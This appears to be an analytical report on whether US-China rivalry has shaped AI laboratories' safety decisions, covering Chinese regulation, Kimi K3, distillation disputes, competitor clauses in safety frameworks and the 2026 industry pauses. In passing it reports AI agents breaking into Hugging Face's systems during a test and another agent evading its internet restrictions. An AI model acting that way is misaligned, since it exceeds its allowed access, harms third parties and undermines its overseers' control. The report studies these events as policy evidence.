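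The best argument for openness comes from an emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models. Kristy Loke, in the same set of Shanghai reports, says that an American closed model refused requests for help with the defence, and that defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead. Defenders who hold a model's weights can use it without the risk that another company's filter will block their requests as malicious. Attackers who hold the weights can avoid the filter too, and one incident cannot show which side gains more.

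Praise for open models as a national contribution could plausibly make them harder to hold back. Xi endorsed openness in the same week that Moonshot launched K3, and a founder who then kept a model closed as too dangerous would be withholding a contribution that the president had just praised. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, took Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing would not abandon open source yet, despite its safety concerns. But she also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

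National interest can also work against open release. In July, Chinese authorities were reportedly considering restrictions on foreign access to the most capable models, including some unreleased ones. Arcesati finds it unclear whether officials are worried about dangerous AI or about losing Chinese know-how. If they are worried about losing know-how, nationalism might keep dangerous weights off the internet for reasons unrelated to safety.

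### Rules that stress content

Chinese companies must file their algorithms with the authorities, assess a service's security before launch and label AI-generated material. Under rules from 2023 they have to remove unlawful content, adjust the model that produced it if necessary, and report the matter. Penalties under China's AI and data laws can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover.

No binding national rule requires Chinese labs to test whether a model could help make a weapon or deceive its operators. A draft Shanghai standard lists these abilities and self-replication, but its detailed testing requirement covers only hacking, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Chinese law. A national governance framework advises developers to test regularly for loss of control, but it sets no penalties for those who don't.

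The grades follow this division closely. Companies do better on the behaviour of finished products, which the law regulates, and fail on dangerous abilities, which it mostly does not. Graylin heard much the same in Shanghai, where laboratories treated safety as compliance with rules they already found burdensome. Regulation therefore explains more of the pattern than any other single factor. It is not a full explanation, because Chinese law allows companies to do more than the minimum, and American companies began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them.

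### What the laboratories think AGI is

Part of the answer may be that Chinese developers are less worried. Graylin reports that they usually define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. Someone who expects AGI to match human workers has less reason to prepare for a system that resists being switched off than someone who expects it to far exceed human abilities. Zhang's signature and Wu's talk of superintelligence show that not everyone shares this view.

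Being behind may also have made safety seem less urgent. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's forum that when Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought it was enough to regulate how people used them. As the models approached the frontier, Chinese leaders began to say more about risk.

Lu's account of the government complicates the simple story about racing. A smaller gap seems to have made China's government take the danger more seriously, whereas in the model of a race between two teams, it makes the leader less careful. Both effects could occur at once. If Lu is right, Chinese executives give officials a reason to demand more safety testing when they say their companies have nearly caught up, and a reason to wait when they stress how far behind China is.

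### Compute, staff and money

A shortage of chips can reduce testing. Lin said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute, and safety researchers would have to compete for what was left. But a company needs no chips to write a safety framework or publish the results of tests it has already run, so the shortage does not explain why a Chinese laboratory has no public rules for acting on its tests. xAI failed even though it can buy Nvidia's best chips without the export restrictions that Chinese companies face.

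Small staffs don't explain much either. Zhipu's safety team is tiny compared with those of the American leaders, but Alibaba, one of the largest technology companies in the world, has almost the same score as Zhipu.

Commercial pressure is a reasonable explanation for Zhipu, whose shareholders expect enormous growth, and for Alibaba, which wants cloud customers. It is a poor one for DeepSeek, which has the lowest grade of the three Chinese companies in the index but the least need to make money. Liang told investors that open research on AGI would come before commercialisation, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), and he controls nearly all the votes. The 2026 funding round broke his earlier principle of no fundraising, no stock-market listing and no commercialisation, as an article translated by Sinocism points out. But DeepSeek had no outside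 investors for years before that.

### Can anyone isolate the effect of national urgency?

Nobody has shown that national urgency is making Chinese laboratories careless. Evidence might include an executive citing the contest with America as a reason to test less, or a laboratory that became less careful after its leaders began to speak in national terms. In their best-known statements, the heads of these companies do not give the contest as a reason to test less. The grades cannot show whether laboratories became less careful after such talk began, because the two sets of scores are only seven months apart and Chinese leaders were talking about the gap with America long before the first.

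Comparing the companies does little to show whether this rhetoric has affected safety work. Zhipu's leaders have spoken of global leadership and "full-stack independence", and Zhipu has the best safety record of the three, slightly ahead of Alibaba. With only three companies, that could easily be chance. Mistral, which has the worst score of all, is of limited use as a comparison. It comes from neither country in the supposed race, but it also uses nationalist framing, building its defence business around European sovereignty.

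National urgency might also affect safety work through government policy, without appearing in anything executives say. Loke writes that Beijing told regulators to prohibit clear dangers narrowly and avoid discouraging innovation. If officials leave tests for dangerous abilities voluntary partly because they want Chinese companies to catch up, then national ambition helped create the gap in the rules. It would then be hard to separate the effects of the two, even with access to every laboratory's files. But officials might equally have left the gap because they thought such dangers were remote, as Lu suggests. The United States has also been slow to regulate them.

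Kimi K3 may offer the best chance to test directly whether national prestige has affected safety work, because Moonshot released it so close to Xi's speech in Shanghai. Evidence that someone moved the release forward for the speech and cut safety tests short to meet the new date would connect prestige to a specific safety decision. Records showing that Moonshot finished its tests and chose the week for publicity would count against that connection, at least for that release.

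## Has it affected safety decisions in the United States?

American decisions are easier to trace than Chinese ones because US officials and executives explain themselves in hearings, essays and social-media posts. Three Chinese announcements since the start of 2025 drew strong reactions: DeepSeek's R1, Eddie Wu's speech on superintelligence and Moonshot's Kimi K3. R1 and K3 were powerful models whose makers said little, while Wu drew attention mainly for what he said. Comparing the reactions gives a rough idea of whether Chinese models or Chinese executives' statements matter more to Americans.

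### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

Americans were talking about a race with China before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The next day, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. Wang is very unlikely to have been responding to R1 so soon after its release. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety the day R1 was released, but he had promised to do so during his campaign.

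R1 gave the existing argument new force. The investor Marc Andreessen called it a "Sputnik moment", and the Portuguese business newspaper Dinheiro Vivo was still repeating the phrase in July 2026. A week after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is the most direct link between a Chinese model and an American release schedule, but Altman did not say that OpenAI would test less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testers' time from months to days, but the rivals the newspaper named were Google, Meta and xAI, all American.

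Anthropic's Amodei used R1 to argue for export controls, even though he thought many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated". He told Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, that people new to the subject had seen a cheap Chinese model and misunderstood why it was cheap. In the same interview, he said DeepSeek's model had done very badly in Anthropic's tests of whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons. He was criticising how DeepSeek had built its model and did not refer to anything Liang Wenfeng had said.

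Most of what followed R1's release concerned trade and industrial policy. OpenAI sent its proposals to the White House in March, and in April the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. R1 probably strengthened the case for both, but neither changed what an American company had to test before releasing a model.

### Eddie Wu's speech, September 2025

Wu's speech is the best case for judging the effect of words alone, although he also used it to announce new Qwen models. It surprised some American specialists because they had thought China was interested mainly in applications. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told NBC News in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* that this view was wrong, and that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in superintelligence.

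Other specialists played the speech down. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said it was notable that Alibaba had set such a grand goal, "but in reality, they're selling cloud services." Irene Zhang, an editor at ChinaTalk, also thought Wu's vision followed from Alibaba's business model. They were probably right about the motive, since the speech also promoted Alibaba's cloud platform.

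Within a week of the speech, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a draft bill that would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. NBC News mentions the bill in the same article but does not say that Wu inspired it, and senators rarely draft a bill in a few days. Anthropic had tightened its rules on Chinese customers earlier that month, before the speech, so that decision cannot have been a reaction to it. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic now refused service to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

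No American safety decision seems to have followed from what Wu said, though readers did get a fair account of it. NBC News quotes him as saying that AGI "now appears inevitable", and the guest column in ChinaTalk (2025) translates the same claim as "now appears to be a certainty".

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, and within hours *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. The weights were not due until 27 July, so developers had to rely on blind comparisons, the company's own figures and a few hours of use. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) put the gap with the United States at "a matter of weeks". That was probably much too small, because Epoch AI has not found a gap of less than four months since 2023.

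K3 raised a real safety concern. Many people had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and after K3 Chan thought it might happen soon. But American companies also risked losing customers. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that the American companies' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition. Chinese models had accounted for at least 30 per cent of business use every week since February on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Singh in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

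In response, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot on X of buying servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies that illegally copied American AI could face sanctions or be placed on the Entity List. The Commerce Department also began investigating how Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips.

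The Commerce Department's November rule on foreign data centres restricted the kind of arrangement that Kratsios alleged in Thailand. K3 may have hastened that rule, but Anthropic had called for closing the loophole in May, before K3 came out. All these measures limit what Chinese companies can buy, and none requires American companies to change how much they test their own models.

### The distillation dispute

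OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and others of distillation in February, and the government joined them in July. Kratsios said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model with a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He accepted that some distillation is legitimate but objected to doing it covertly. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House called the copying "industrial-scale" theft.

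Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, about five weeks before Moonshot released K3, so Fable's outputs could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot might have distilled older American models before that. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of the evaluation company Arena, told The Information that Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models". Distillation and skill could both have helped, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without Anthropic's access records or Moonshot's training data.

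Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment on the accusation. Its silence is weak evidence of guilt, because the company was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong and had good reason to avoid a public argument with a government that was considering sanctions. China's internet regulator apparently had suspicions too, since it later investigated both Moonshot and DeepSeek over their use of Claude. The regulator was probably more worried about Chinese data leaving the country than about American companies' rights, but its investigation makes it harder to argue that Americans made up the companies' use of Claude.

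Anthropic warned in February that copied models could lose their safeguards. If they do, sanctions may not fix the problem once anyone can download the copies. Semafor's technology editor argued that Washington "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen its own defences instead.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 and added a clause about other developers. It applies when another company releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger, on four conditions:

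1. It must rigorously confirm that the other company has done this.
2. It must judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must announce the change publicly.
4. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other company's.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the extra danger that OpenAI's own model adds. If criminals can already download a model that breaks into banks, a strict filter on OpenAI's equally capable model prevents less crime than it otherwise would. But each company could use this reasoning to weaken its safeguards in response to another's, until all of them had weak safeguards. The fourth condition only slows that process.

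The clause does not name Chinese companies, though a powerful open-weight model from one of them could obviously trigger it. A founder's claim to have caught up would not be enough to trigger it, because OpenAI has to confirm what the model can do. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It would have had to say so publicly, and in August 2026 it was tightening its controls.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Since February 2026, the policy has made such a pause conditional on a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic feared that if careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace. This concern is reasonable up to a point, but the commitment no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

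Anthropic's condition also applies to competitors in general, and its closest competitor is OpenAI. Claims that China is catching up therefore have little effect on the commitment while another American company is closer to Anthropic. The policy also does not prevent Anthropic from pausing without a lead, and the company did pause some of its work that summer.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the two leading American companies slowed parts of their work, even though newspapers in mid-July were reporting the narrowest American lead yet. This suggests that the shrinking lead had not made American laboratories careless.

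Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the day Moonshot announced K3. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models after another agent evaded its internet restrictions, and then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal.

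On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm of agents might do (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The heads of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal within two days.

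This is good evidence that a narrow gap does not stop American companies from acting cautiously once they have seen something go badly wrong. It is less conclusive about a race with China, because K3 had slipped down the rankings by September and the gap looked larger again. Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the West could slow down without losing its dominance because China was too far behind. If the companies agreed, they were acting cautiously at a time when they did not expect caution to lose them their lead.

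Their caution also had limits. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between two of its pauses, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

### How Amodei's essay treats China

Amodei wanted to slow AI development without giving up the American lead. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. Anthropic promised to accept them regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also wanted restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against model theft, and action on distillation.

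*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels in Amodei's proposals for China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he modelled on the Cold War treaties on missile numbers. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. This serious difficulty explains why the plan starts with inspectors inside companies. China would also have to let these inspectors in, and Amodei's chip controls give it little reason to.

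The article also uses a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to criticise the chip controls. In the relevant case, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, and taking away its chips does not change that belief. But fewer chips would slow the sprint, which would give the leader more time even if the laggard still wanted to overtake it.

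In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. These are fair questions, because how much safety the United States should give up to stay ahead depends on the answers.

Others in the American debate also use the lead as a reason for caution. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend it to gain time to manage risks and leverage in negotiations. They also recommend technology that would let countries that distrust each other check whether an agreement is being kept. The arguments for a lead and for a slowdown can therefore support each other, at least while the lead is large. Amodei acknowledged that the size of the lead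 limits how far democratic countries can slow down (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*).

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American laws, including a limit on the speed of self-improvement. Amodei still wanted to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Zvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was itself racing to superintelligence and inducing others to do the same. On that view, much of the pressure Amodei wants to relieve comes from American companies, including his own.

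### President Trump's answer

Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". Within three days of the essay, he had called fear of AI a "hoax". Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

These claims about rivalry affect safety through policy. Someone who believes the winner takes everything has little reason to accept any agreement that might keep them from winning. But neither man needed a Chinese executive to give him the idea, and Joe Tsai had said the opposite.

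Trump objected more to the word "slowdown" than to precautions. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, and Amodei later said that it recommended steps similar to his own. So the fear of losing to China blocked limits on speed more than inspection. However, the accord has no legal force, and companies face no penalty for breaking it.

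### What has come of the US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments' announcements were otherwise nearly the same.

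On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Shared testing methods would be useful even if the two countries don't trust each other, since a test for dangerous biological knowledge works the same way in both.

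The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own and that humans should always be involved. China's official news agency reported that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is vaguer than Bessent's account, and the two accounts don't show that both sides accepted the same limit on weapons.

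Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips remained in dispute. The Commerce Department had issued its rule on foreign data centres three days before the meeting. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that AI had "some bad elements" to manage, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

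The details of the incident channel were still undecided at the time of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is working or the exchange of testing methods has begun. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. So far, the dialogue has produced a principle about weapons and a promise to talk, but has not required any American laboratory to change its safety practices.

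### Do Americans quote the Chinese founders?

When American officials explain a decision, they seldom mention what Chinese founders say. Kratsios cited chips and distillation, and Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, both about American systems. Even press reports often leave out the founders. The first Axios report on K3 gives Moonshot's specifications and prices but quotes nobody from the company, and Chan explained Washington's fears without quoting Yang Zhilin. Wu's speech itself got more attention, mostly from China specialists.

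The American companies quote Chinese executives when it helps their case. Anthropic has quoted their complaints about the chip shortage, and OpenAI has quoted a remark by Zhipu's chairman. These quotations seem accurate, but they may leave out much of what the speakers think.

Liang is the best example. He told investors that compute was short, which supports the case for export controls, but in the same meeting he said that the lack of Nvidia's chips was forcing everyone to make Chinese ones work, which supports the case against them. Some coverage also leaves out his hedges. Dinheiro Vivo, for example, gives only one of his several estimates of the gap. An American official could quote Liang accurately to argue either that China is close to the United States or that it is far behind.
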